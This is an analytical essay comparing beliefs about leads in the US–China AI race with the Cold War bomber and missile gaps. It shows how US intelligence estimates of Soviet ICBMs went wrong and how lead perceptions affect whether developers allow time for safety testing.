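# Perceived and actual leads in the AI race, and the precedent of the Cold War missile gap

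## What a lead is and how beliefs about it go wrong

The missile gap was a belief, common in the United States from 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. In early 1960, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history by Bird and Bird that the CIA published, gives the actual number as four. The United States had about forty, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*.

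The forecast appeared in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a formal joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies. A board under the Director of Central Intelligence drafted each NIE from the agencies' contributions, and an agency that disagreed could record its own figure as a dissent. The estimates were secret, but their gist leaked into public debate, where politicians compared it with the number of missiles the United States planned to build. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* defines the gap as this comparison between planned American strength and mistaken estimates of future Soviet strength.

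Artificial intelligence has revived comparisons with the missile gap. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, told the Senate within days that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. Liu and Widder (2026) compare the two alarms in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*. Christopher Mouton had already listed an "artificial intelligence gap" among modern American anxieties in RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023). Vagle (2026) takes the comparison furthest in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, arguing that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down are misreading what Beijing can do. Judging a claim like that requires knowing what kind of lead is in dispute and who has seen what evidence.

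### A lead in months

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems at a given time. Some are closed, and customers can use them only through the developer's own service. Others are open-weight, which means the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can download, run and alter the model. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said in a CNAS round-up (2026) that Chinese open-weight models are increasingly popular around the world because they are a free and customizable alternative to closed American frontier models.

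Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, are working towards the same level of ability, such as a model's being able to pass a fixed set of tests.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes a model at this level | 1 January | 1 April |
| Releases it | 1 May | 1 June |

The **true lead** is the number of months by which one side's best existing system is ahead of the other's, released or not. Birch reaches on 1 April the level that Alder reached on 1 January, so Alder's true lead is three months. The **deployment lag** is the time between a model existing inside its developer and outsiders being able to observe it, which here is four months for Alder and two for Birch. The **released lead** is the gap between the best models each side has made public. Outsiders see Alder's model on 1 May and Birch's on 1 June, and they conclude that Alder is one month ahead. The three quantities fit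 together simply:

released lead = true lead + Birch's deployment lag − Alder's deployment lag

With the dates above, the sum is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. If Birch had released its model on the day it was finished, the sum would be 3 + 0 − 4 = −1, and Birch would have appeared to the public to be a month ahead when it was actually three months behind.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a mathematical model of two competing AI firms with the same deployment lag. The public gap in the model is therefore the actual gap as it stood one lag ago. When the lags differ, as Alder's and Birch's do, the public gap can be wrong even about the past.

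The **perceived lead** is what one side believes the true lead to be, and each side has its own estimate. On 1 April, Birch's managers have just finished a model that beats anything Alder has on public display. If Alder improves at a steady pace, its public products that day match its internal work of 1 December, which was a month short of the level Birch has just reached. On the public record alone, Birch's managers would think they are a month ahead. Since they hold back models themselves, they also make an **allowance for hidden progress**, the number of months of progress they think Alder may be hiding. An allowance of four months gives the right answer, that Birch is three months behind. An allowance of eight puts it seven months behind. Alder's managers make the same calculation with their own guess about Birch. The two estimates need not agree, and both sides can even believe they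 are behind.

Measuring a lead only in months also leaves out what the lead is in. The Soviet Union was first to test an ICBM successfully, in August 1957. The United States was first to have one ready for use, in September 1959, about four months before the first Soviet missile went on duty. Both countries could claim a lead, but only the American lead was in usable weapons. A similar problem arises in AI. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a few months' advantage in models means very little militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb the technology. That seems right for armies, but less obviously so for a developer that can use a new model in its own research the day training ends.

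### Why a decision follows the perceived lead

A lead is useful partly because the side that holds it can use the time for other work. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes plans for dealing with misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. Several of the plans start from how much lead time is available for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years, and in Plan C, a leading company has two to nine months from its own lead.

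But a developer can only plan around the lead it thinks it has. Suppose Alder is three months ahead of Birch, and its safety team asks for three months of testing before work on the next system continues. If management believes Alder is six months ahead, it can agree and expect to still be three months ahead afterward. If management believes the two companies are level, agreeing will seem to give Birch a three-month lead, and the team will probably not get its tests. Overestimating the lead also has a drawback, because the managers who thought they had six months will finish testing and find that Birch has caught up.

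Fudenberg and Koh formalize the same point in a model where each firm chooses its development speed at every moment. A firm can race, developing at full speed, or pace, developing only as fast as safety work can keep up. In the version with a deployment lag, a firm's strategy is a rule that sets its speed based on everything it has observed: its own development so far, its rival's development up to one lag ago, and the fact that no disaster has happened yet. The rule can't depend on the rival's present position, because the firm can't observe it.

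There is some experimental evidence that people's position in a race affects how much risk they take. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between a safe move and a faster, unsafe one. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe move more often than players who were ahead. This finding was exploratory, since the researchers looked for it after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. The players could also see each other's moves every round, whereas AI developers mostly have to estimate their rivals' progress.

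### Four sources of error

Bird and Bird list several causes of the missile gap, including Soviet secrecy, thin intelligence collection, deceptive Soviet announcements and biased analysis. They also list the success of Soviet missile tests, so the alarm began from something true. Outside the Cold War, it helps to group the causes slightly differently, into missing data, estimates of actual numbers based on capacity, deliberate concealment or boasting, and interests that favour one answer.

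**Missing data.** Sherman Kent chaired the board that drafted the National Intelligence Estimates. In a briefing note of February 1961, which survives in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), he acknowledged gaps in what the agencies knew about Soviet missiles. They could monitor test firings, so he felt that they stood on "reasonably firm ground" on development and performance. The evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal", and Kent would have preferred to give no numbers, but the weapon was too important to leave them out. The analysts reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was no deployment. This was reasonable, since American cameras had covered only part of the country. But by that reasoning, only a search of every place where missiles might stand could have shown that they were not there.

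Giving a range instead of a single figure did not prevent the error either. According to the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, all members of the US Intelligence Board agreed that the Soviet Union was unlikely to have more than 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, and some leaned towards the high end of the 140 to 200 range. The actual number was far below 140, so even the low end they had considered was much too high.

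Outsiders can test a released AI model thoroughly and still learn little about its developer's unreleased models. Even the lead in released models is uncertain. The Cipher Brief cites 2026 estimates of China's lag that range from three to about seven months.

**Inferring actual numbers from capacity.** When analysts cannot count something directly, they count what goes into making it. American analysts worked out the floor space of Soviet factories, assumed that the factories used it efficiently and got faster with practice, and derived a rate of production. In the NIE of early 1960, the low projection corresponded to the output of one plant and the high projection to the output of two. Such a calculation may be a good estimate of how many missiles a factory could make, but it is not evidence that anyone has made them.

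The usual stand-in for AI is compute, the chips and data centres on which developers train and run their models. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI and says that democracies hold a substantial lead in it. Anthropic competes at that frontier and wants the United States to guard its advantage, so it is not neutral, but its claim about compute is reasonable. A lead in chips does not necessarily mean an equal lead in models, though. A side can use its chips for something else. It can also get further than its chips would suggest through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which can cheaply narrow a measured gap. A speaker in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* points out that distillation keeps the copier behind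 the frontier, but still worries about it because a model months behind a very capable one may itself be very capable.

The Soviet Union both hid its missile program and boasted about it. It closed most of its territory to foreigners, while its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, bragged that its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Greg Thielmann's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* (Arms Control Association) quotes him explaining to his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. The secrecy made the boasting work, because foreigners could not go and check. In June 1959 two CIA analysts accepted as fact the Soviet claim that mass production of ICBMs had begun.

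If a rival only hides its abilities, observers may guess too low or too high, but boasting pushes their guesses up. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the AI researcher Missy Cummings thinks AI is especially prone to such overestimates because advances are relatively easy to fake. She argues that other countries may then spend heavily trying to match an ability that nobody has.

**Interests that favour one answer.** In the NIE of August 1960, Air Force intelligence expected about four times as many Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961 as Army and Navy intelligence did. A large Soviet force was an argument for a large American bomber and missile force, which the Air Force would run. The high figures also helped Democrats who wanted the presidency in 1960. Thielmann describes both benefits but adds that it is hard to reach firm conclusions about motive. That caution seems right to me,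 also because the Army and Navy had an interest of their own. They competed with the Air Force for the same money, so a low estimate of the Soviet force helped their case, yet their figure was the closest to the truth, though still too high. Knowing who gains from an estimate is a good reason to check it, but doesn't settle whether it is wrong.

Similar questions apply to official American warnings about Chinese AI. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which reported in 2021. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the commission was full of industry insiders. It warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and recommended measures including a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI.

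### What a rival can do and what it intends

An estimate can also be wrong about a rival's capability, meaning what it is able to build, or about its intention, meaning what it has decided to build.

The missile gap was mostly an error about intention. American experts correctly estimated that the first Soviet ICBM weighed about 500,000 pounds and carried a 6,000-pound warhead, and they recognized that it worked. But they did not know that, as the CIA later concluded, the Soviet leadership had decided some time in 1958 to deploy only a small number of these missiles and press on towards a better design. The first model was huge, needed a great deal of support equipment, and could not be kept fueled for long. The analysts also misjudged capability, since they had little sense of how awkward the missile would be to deploy in quantity. But further study of its thrust or range would not have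 revealed the Soviet decision.

Officials at the time knew the distinction but still had trouble with it. Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, told Congress in January 1960 that earlier figures had dealt with "theoretical Soviet capability" and that the new ones described what the Soviet Union would probably do. Senators suspected that the administration had changed the measure to make the gap disappear. As late as June 1961, the State Department's intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman, wanted the NIE to give both the largest force the Soviet Union could have and the force it probably had. Until 1960, the public argument had mixed the two kinds of figure by comparing the largest possible Soviet force with the force the United States planned to build.

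Much of the talk about a Chinese lead in AI has the same ambiguity. "China could train a frontier model by next summer" and "China will" are different forecasts that need different evidence. Ruby Scanlon, also of the Center for a New American Security, says that the Chinese government was "really pushing this diffusion agenda", meaning wide use of AI across the economy. A government with that priority might use its chips to run existing models rather than to be first with a new one. An observer who assumed that China was putting everything into reaching the frontier would then overestimate its progress, much as the Air Force overestimated the Soviet Union's. Priorities can change, though. Oleg Penkovskiy, the Soviet colonel who told the CIA in 1961 that the great missile programme was a bluff, warned in the same report that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. Within two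 years its four launchers had become 91.

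## How American estimates produced the bomber and missile gaps

The bomber gap began in April 1955, when Western observers saw as many as ten new four-engine jet bombers flying in formation during rehearsals for Moscow's May Day parade. The previous year's parade had featured one. The bomber, which Western analysts came to call the Bison, looked like a match for the American B-52, a heavy bomber that could carry nuclear weapons to another continent. American intelligence had not expected series production of the Bison to start until the third quarter of 1955.

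On 27 April the CIA briefed the National Security Council, where the president and his senior advisers discussed military policy. The notes survive as the National Security Archive's *May Day* (1955), and they show how the Air Force got from a sighting to a fleet:

- Ten bombers in the air at once meant that at least 17 existed.
- If 17 existed, production had probably begun in August 1954, and the factory would have built 55 by the end of 1955.
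- Production would peak at 13 a month by the end of 1957, by which time the total would be 247.

The previous estimate had been 50 bombers in service by mid-1957.

Only the figure of ten came from observation. The rest of the estimate came from rules about how air forces and factories normally operate, such as what share of a fleet can fly on a given day and how quickly an assembly line speeds up. The rules were sensible enough, but the calculation also depended on the assumption that the Soviet Union wanted 247 of these aircraft, which the rules couldn't show.

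### From ten bombers to seven hundred

The more famous sighting came at the Aviation Day display in July 1955. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviet Air Force flew what appear to have been the same ten Bisons around the reviewing stand in different formations. Spectators thought there were at least 20. Allowing for aircraft under repair, that implied a fleet of up to 40, though probably only ten existed.

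Accounts differ on the details: some say 28 aircraft passed the stand, and the CIA's own history is inconsistent about whether the shock came on Aviation Day or May Day. The deception gets too much of the blame. The Air Force had already calculated its figure of 247 bombers in April, from ten real aircraft, and the deception added false evidence to a line of reasoning already in use.

In March 1956 the intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet ability to attack the United States. They judged that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, a turboprop heavy bomber that first appeared in July 1955. They expected it to have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959.

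The drafters acknowledged that they had little evidence for this. "We lack sufficient intelligence to estimate with a confidence that satisfies us", they wrote of the planned size of the Soviet bomber force. They reasoned instead from what Soviet leaders must want. They argued that those leaders would feel they had to be able to strike American nuclear forces, and would put substantial effort into bombers because long-range missiles would not be ready for that task before 1959. The drafters also listed ways they could be wrong, including that the Soviet Union might concentrate on missiles instead.

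According to the CIA, the Soviet Union never regarded the Bison as satisfactory and built fewer than 100 of them. In the NIE of February 1960, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the agencies put the whole heavy bomber force at 135 for the middle of that year. They had once expected 700 by mid-1959. An estimate from 1954, made before anyone had seen ten Bisons together, had projected about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. The additional evidence made the forecast less accurate because analysts took a sign that the programme was early as a sign that it was large.

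### What the U-2 did to the bomber gap

The U-2, an American reconnaissance aircraft that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, first crossed the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956. Accounts differ on how its photographs affected the bomber estimate. In one widely repeated version, a flight on 9 July found thirty Bison bombers on an airfield near Leningrad, and analysts multiplied that figure by the number of Soviet bomber bases, which increased the overestimate.

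The CIA's own histories don't support the thirty-bomber story. The CIA's history of the U-2 programme (1992) reports that the July flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. The Air Force had been claiming that almost 100 existed. The White House used the photographs to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s to "catch up". The routes don't match the story either. The flight over Leningrad was on 4 July, and the two flights on 9 July covered Eastern Europe, Ukraine and Belorussia.

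The U-2 provided evidence against the overestimates from the start, but the official estimates took longer to come down. The 1992 history treats the summer of 1956 as the end of the bomber gap. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* says the agencies overstated Soviet production until the end of 1957, and that their projections approached the actual figures only in 1958. Both can be right, since a president can stop believing an estimate well before his intelligence agencies revise it.

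Two things help explain the delay. The agencies believed that Soviet long-range bombers had about 25 home bases, so after seeing nine empty ones they still had not seen most of the bases. Also, few of the people writing estimates could see the photographs, so many analysts kept working without evidence their own agency had. The CIA's Office of Security tied clearance to particular posts, kept the photographs in a locked room and judged the information too sensitive to use in CIA publications.

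### Why Eisenhower kept the photographs secret

Congress knew even less. In November 1956 the CIA began to give out lower figures for Bison production without revealing where they came from, and officials who knew were not free to explain. Some members of Congress, who had never heard of the U-2, suspected political motives. They thought the Air Force might have inflated the old figures to get more money, or the White House might have ordered the new ones to save money.

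The Soviet government knew about the flights despite the secrecy. Soviet radar had picked up the aircraft, fighters had tried to reach it, and on 10 July 1956 the Soviet Union delivered a protest note with details of the first two routes. The note left out Moscow and Leningrad, where Soviet radar had lost track of the plane. President Eisenhower was more worried about how the American public and the rest of the world would react. The flights broke international law, and he feared that Americans would be shocked to learn of them. Soviet protests were one thing, he told Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, but "any loss of confidence by our own people would be quite another". That October he added that people abroad would see the flights as provocative.

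Publishing the photographs would also have revealed that the United States had worded its official reply to the Soviet note to conceal the U-2 flights. The reply denied that any American "military planes" had flown over the Soviet Union on the days in question, which was true because the U-2 belonged to the CIA and had civilian pilots.

The same fear limited how much there was to publish. Eisenhower had approved the programme on the CIA's assurance that the flights would go almost unnoticed. When the Soviet Union protested, he stopped them, and for months he resisted requests to resume deep flights. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission*, the CIA flew only 24 missions over the Soviet Union. So few flights provided little evidence about so large a country, and this became a serious handicap once analysts had to look for missiles at unknown sites rather than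 bombers on known airfields.

### Sputnik and the first missile figures

On 27 August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS reported a successful ICBM test (*Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test*, 1957). The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October and a much heavier second satellite on 3 November.

Sputnik astonished the American public, but the analysts had less reason to be surprised. In an estimate written before the launch, they had said that the Soviet Union could orbit a satellite in 1957 and would probably try to be first. In the same estimate, they had expected a Soviet ICBM to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961. After Sputnik, they moved that date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to a December CIA briefing, *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957). The pre-Sputnik forecast was more accurate, since the first Soviet ICBM went on duty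 around January 1960.

The Gaither report came between Sputnik and the revision. Eisenhower had asked a panel under H. Rowan Gaither of the Ford Foundation to study civil defence, and its members widened the study to cover every aspect of surviving a nuclear war. They reported on 7 November 1957, four days after the second Sputnik. They expected the Soviet Union to have a significant ICBM force by 1959 and warned that American bombers on their airfields would be almost defenceless against it. The report was secret, but newspapers had published the gist by the end of the year. Readers must have taken it as independent confirmation of the Soviet lead, though the panel had no separate source of information about Soviet missiles.

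The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a special NIE issued that December, sets out the agencies' reasoning. They had detected four launches from the new test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, two in late summer and two that carried satellites. They estimated the rockets' power from the satellites' announced weights. The second satellite weighed 1,120 pounds, and one kind of rocket that could put that into orbit could also send a 2,000-pound warhead 5,000 to 6,000 nautical miles, far enough to reach the United States. They recognized that the satellite launches were little evidence of accuracy, because a satellite can miss its planned orbit by more than a missile can miss its target. The Joint Staff's intelligence deputy thought that the two summer launches had also been satellite tests, and that the ICBM test programme had not yet begun.

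This analysis of the rocket's performance was careful, but the estimate of missile numbers had almost no evidence behind it. The drafters wrote that the Soviet Union "will probably" have up to ten prototype ICBMs ready by mid-1959 at the latest. That was a forecast. They then wrote that missiles, launch sites and crews "could probably" follow fast enough to give it 100 ICBMs about a year after the first ten, and 500 after two or at most three years, which was a statement about industrial capacity. They acknowledged that their definition of a "substantial" capability as 500 missiles was arbitrary.

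### Estimating missiles nobody had found

The agencies repeated the figures in August 1958, with the first ten missiles now due during 1959, 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or at the latest 1962. In a footnote to this estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, they explained that they had picked 100 and 500 arbitrarily to give some measure of Soviet capacity, and that the numbers did "not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles". They also admitted to having no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to produce or deploy ICBMs. Hurried readers, or senators who had only a leaked number, would still conclude that the Soviet Union would have 500 missiles by 1961.

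The Soviet Union then launched almost no ICBMs in the second half of 1958, but resumed testing at a steady pace in 1959. In the NIE of November 1959, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1959), the agencies concluded that the programme was "orderly" and not a "crash" effort. They did not know whether series production had begun and had no evidence of a launch site for operational use, but they advised planners to assume that the Soviet Union would have about ten ICBMs ready by 1 January 1960.

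Soviet boasting helped persuade American analysts that series production of ICBMs had begun. In December 1957 they had accepted the TASS announcement, which was true, partly because earlier Soviet statements of this kind had usually been true. That made later false claims more believable. A year later Soviet spokesmen said falsely that ICBMs were in mass production, and Khrushchev claimed a missile with a range of 8,000 miles. By November 1959 the agencies were writing that there had been "ample time" for series production to begin, "as implied by Soviet claims". The analysts also had other reasons for believing in series production. In another estimate from 1960, also published by the US State Department, they cited the time since the first tests, the success of the tests and the faster rate of firing in 1959.

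The agencies had no launchers to count, so in February 1960 they tried to work out how many the Soviet Union would want. They calculated that 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961 would give it a very good chance of crippling the bases of the Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force. But bombers already in the air, missiles in protected sites and submarines could still strike back. The majority reasoned that Soviet planners would not regard such an attack as decisive, so they would not pay for a crash programme, and there was no sign of one. They would probably settle for a force big enough to deter an attack or to strike first if one seemed to be coming.

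This reasoning produced the range of 140 to 200 for mid-1961. The agencies had rightly shifted from estimating what Soviet factories could build to estimating what the Soviet leadership would want. But they did so by imagining themselves as Soviet planners, and American planners would not have left the first ICBM almost entirely undeployed while they waited for a better one, as the Soviets did.

### Why the agencies disagreed

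The February 1960 estimate also shows that the Air Force and the majority disagreed about the future size of the Soviet ICBM force rather than its current size. Both expected 35 Soviet ICBMs on launchers in mid-1960, and the Air Force's figure of 185 for mid-1961 was within the majority's range. Their forecasts diverged after that, with the Air Force expecting 640 by mid-1963 and the majority 350 to 450.

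The difference came from opposite views of Soviet aims. Air Force intelligence believed that the Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would keep building until they had it. The majority thought they would stop short of that. A long series of photographs showing no launch sites might have settled the disagreement, but a photograph of a launch site could not have.

By August 1960 the agencies had reviewed all their evidence again and could identify no troops training with ICBMs and no operational launch site apart from the test range. In that month's NIE, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they gave up on a common figure and described three possible Soviet programmes. The director of the CIA backed a programme reaching 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. The State Department, the Joint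 Staff and the Defense Secretary's office fell between the CIA and the Air Force. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memorandum, gives the three forecasts for mid-1961 as 150 for the CIA, 200 for the Air Force and 50 for the Army and Navy.

The Army and Navy had cut their estimate for mid-1961 from 140 to 50 in six months, while the Air Force had raised its own from 185 to 200. Nearly all of the change came from how each side treated an unsuccessful search. The majority called the direct evidence insufficient and turned to indirect argument. Army intelligence objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that setting this negative evidence aside led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

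The Army had the stronger argument. If the Soviet Union had planned to have 150 launchers by mid-1961, in complexes of eight (the size analysts later assumed), it would have needed about 19 complexes. Sites took around 18 months or more to prepare, so work on nearly all of them would have been under way by early 1960. If American cameras had covered a quarter of the possible locations, and the complexes were scattered at random, the chance of missing every one would have been 0.75¹⁹, or about 0.4 per cent. With only a tenth covered, it would have been about 14 per cent. For a programme of two complexes, the chance would have been 56 per cent with a quarter covered and 81 per cent with a tenth covered. Failing to find any complexes in a partial search is therefore fairly strong evidence against a large force, but only weak evidence against a small one.

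The calculation overstates the chance that the searches would have found missiles, though. Clouds hid some targets, and the Soviet Union had good reason to put missiles where the U-2 had not been. The Air Force general Curtis LeMay argued that it had done so. Analysts also didn't yet know what a finished ICBM site looked like, so they could have photographed one without recognizing it. These are good reasons to lower the bottom of the estimated range slowly, but they don't justify the Air Force's decision to raise the top.

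In 1960 Eisenhower had grounds to doubt that there was a missile gap, but he could not be certain, although many retellings say he was. His own agencies still expected the Soviet Union to have well over 100 ICBMs in mid-1961, far more than the United States would have. After the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960 and put the pilot on trial, he no longer had reason to keep the flights secret. But the photographs he could then have released to the public showed only that the U-2 flights had found no missiles in the places they covered.

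### How the estimate fell in 1961

The NIE of August 1960 could not draw on satellite photographs, because the United States recovered the first film from Corona, a reconnaissance satellite, later that month. That film covered more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together, and a satellite could return repeatedly without risking a pilot. Early in 1961 the new Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, searched Corona photographs for the very large launchers that the first Soviet ICBM needed and found none.

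The official estimate of Soviet ICBMs fell in two steps. According to the military writer Gresham, the agencies put the number at 50 to 100 in the NIE of June 1961. In an annex from that month, the CIA (1961) reported that it now had good information on bomber production and on which units flew the bombers. Its missile estimates still relied much more on indirect evidence and on ideas about Soviet military thinking.

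The second step came in September, when the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) replaced the June figures with an estimate of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. The agencies had identified ICBM complexes in the field for the first time, and because these closely resembled installations at the test ranges, they knew what to look for. Many suspected sites turned out to hold no missiles. The agencies judged that they had good coverage of more than half the areas where deployment was most likely.

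They also explained both ends of the range. The low figure assumed only a few launchers, at the test range and one operational complex, perhaps Plesetsk in the north. The high figure added a few more complexes that the cameras might have missed. This allowance for hidden progress was modest and had a stated reason, whereas in the earlier estimates, assumptions about hidden missiles had accounted for almost the whole number.

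The table compares the estimates with what later evidence established. For mid-1960, the comparison is based on the assumption that the Soviet Union had no more ICBMs on launchers than it did a year later.

| Estimate | Projected for | Soviet ICBMs projected | Later established |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1958 to mid-1959 | up to 10 prototypes | none |
| | mid-1959 to mid-1960 | 100, as a measure of capacity | 4 or fewer |
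| | mid-1960 to mid-1962 | 500, as a measure of capacity | 4 in mid-1961 |
| August 1958 | 1959 | 10 prototypes | none |
| | 1960 | 100, as a measure of capacity | 4 or fewer |
| | 1961 or 1962 | 500, as a measure of capacity | 4 in mid-1961 |
| November 1959 | 1 January 1960 | about 10 | first missile going on duty |
| February 1960 | mid-1960 | 35 | 4 or fewer |
| | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 |
| | mid-1962 | 250–350 | between 4 and 91 |
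| | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 91 |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA), 200 (Air Force) | 4 |
| | mid-1963 | 200 (Army and Navy), 400 (CIA), 700 (Air Force) | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | 4 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | about 4 |
| | mid-1963 | 75–125 | 91 |

Only the last row's range contains the true number. The agencies reached that range by counting the complexes they knew were under construction, adding some for those they had not found, and allowing for the time it took to finish a site. They were now projecting from what they had seen, although they still overestimated the current number and in later years would make estimates that were too low.

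The agencies had also estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them in range of Western Europe, and the same photographs supported almost exactly that figure. Indirect methods had therefore worked reasonably well for a weapon that the Soviet leadership had decided to deploy in large numbers, but had failed badly for the ICBM, which it had decided not to deploy in large numbers.

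Air Force intelligence disagreed with the September figures, estimating that the Soviet Union had had about 50 operational ICBM launchers in mid-1961 and would have about 250 by mid-1963. It reasoned that because the first missile had been available early and had performed well in tests, the Soviet Union must have deployed it in substantial numbers. Much the same inference, from a weapon's capability to its numbers, had produced the estimate of 247 Bisons in 1955. But the disagreement had narrowed since August 1960, when the Air Force and CIA estimates for mid-1963 differed by 300 launchers. The Air Force estimate was now 125 above the top of the majority's range.

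It is disputed how much the Soviet colonel Oleg Penkovskiy contributed to the correction. Gresham credits some of the material in the September estimate to him. The phrase "clandestine sources" appears only once in the declassified text, in connection with the Soviet army's wish for medium-range missiles, but censors have removed many of the lines describing the evidence. The timing suggests that satellite photographs were the main cause. Penkovskiy first met Western intelligence officers in April 1961, but the June estimate was still 50 to 100, and it fell to 10 to 25 after a summer of satellite pictures. He may still have contributed to the June reduction, since the CIA's figure for mid-1961 had been 150 the year before. He could also report on why the Soviet Union had built so few long-range missiles, which photographs could not show.

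## What Washington and Moscow did on the strength of those estimates

American missile plans grew between 1957 and early 1961, while estimates of Soviet strength were high. They were still growing in the autumn of 1961, when the agencies had just cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. If governments act on their perceived lead, the plans should have shrunk at that point. Soviet leaders always knew how few missiles they had, so their policy depended instead on what they thought Americans believed. This perception changed in October 1961.

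### Bombers and the first missiles

The United States built more than 2,000 B-47 medium jet bombers and nearly 750 B-52s. The B-47 entered service in 1951, four years before the Bison sightings, so much of this fleet can't have been a response to the bomber gap, although popular accounts treat it as one. The B-52 fits that account better, because the Air Force cited the Soviet bombers when it pressed for faster production. The White House refused some of its requests, however, after seeing the U-2 photographs.

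The ICBM programme also predates the missile gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years’ Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* records a December 1955 directive to deploy 120 missiles by January 1960. At the time, nobody had tested an ICBM. In November 1956, a revised plan dropped four squadrons of Atlas, the first American ICBM.

Atlas first flew successfully in December 1957, two months after Sputnik. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, three Atlas missiles with nuclear warheads went on full alert on 31 October 1959, and a few months later the United States had about a dozen. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the mistaken American sprint hastened the arrival of ICBMs, but the dates don't support that very well. Fear of a Soviet lead may have kept the programme from slipping further, but the first American ICBMs arrived later, and in far smaller numbers,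 than a timetable set before the missile gap had called for. The fear more likely affected how many missiles followed. According to the U.S. Space Force, there were 132 Atlas launchers by the end of 1962, the year Titan, a second large ICBM, entered service.

The United States used missiles based in Europe as a stopgap while ICBMs were scarce. Thor missiles could reach the Soviet Union from England but not from America, and by 1960 four Royal Air Force squadrons in England had 15 each. The United States also put intermediate-range missiles in Italy and Turkey.

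Most of the eventual force would consist of two newer weapons, Minuteman and Polaris. Minuteman was a solid-fuelled ICBM that could be launched from an underground silo within minutes. Polaris was a missile that a submarine could fire from under water, which made it very hard to destroy in a surprise attack. In January 1961 the outgoing Eisenhower administration set goals of 540 Minutemen by mid-1964 and 19 Polaris submarines, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*. At 16 missiles a submarine, that comes to 844 missiles, about twice the 400 ICBM launchers that the director of the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have by mid-1963. Eisenhower left office with these plans even though he doubted the missile gap.

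### The gap in the 1960 campaign

John F. Kennedy had attacked the administration over missiles since 1958. In the televised debates of 1960, he said that the Soviet Union had made "a breakthrough in missiles" and would have more of them than the United States over the next three years.

Most of what the public knew came from leaks, and the Air Force leaked the highest figures. At a JFK Library panel discussion, *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian John Prados described one way a secret estimate reached the newspapers. Early in 1960, CIA director Allen Dulles refused to tell a Senate committee what the latest estimate said. Senator Stuart Symington then asked him to divide 36 by 12. Dulles did so, and the next day's New York Times reported that the head of the CIA had conceded a three-to-one Soviet lead. The Soviet Union had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of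 that year, according to the Arms Control Association.

Before the election, Dulles gave Kennedy a forecast of Soviet strength but did not compare it with American strength. His briefings therefore do not support the common claim that Kennedy knew the gap was false and used it anyway. Dulles briefed him twice, for more than two hours on 23 July and for about half an hour on 19 September. At the first briefing, Dulles covered Soviet missiles and bombers. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles replied that this was a question for the Defense Department. Day's *Of myths and missiles* takes this exchange from Dulles's letter to Eisenhower.

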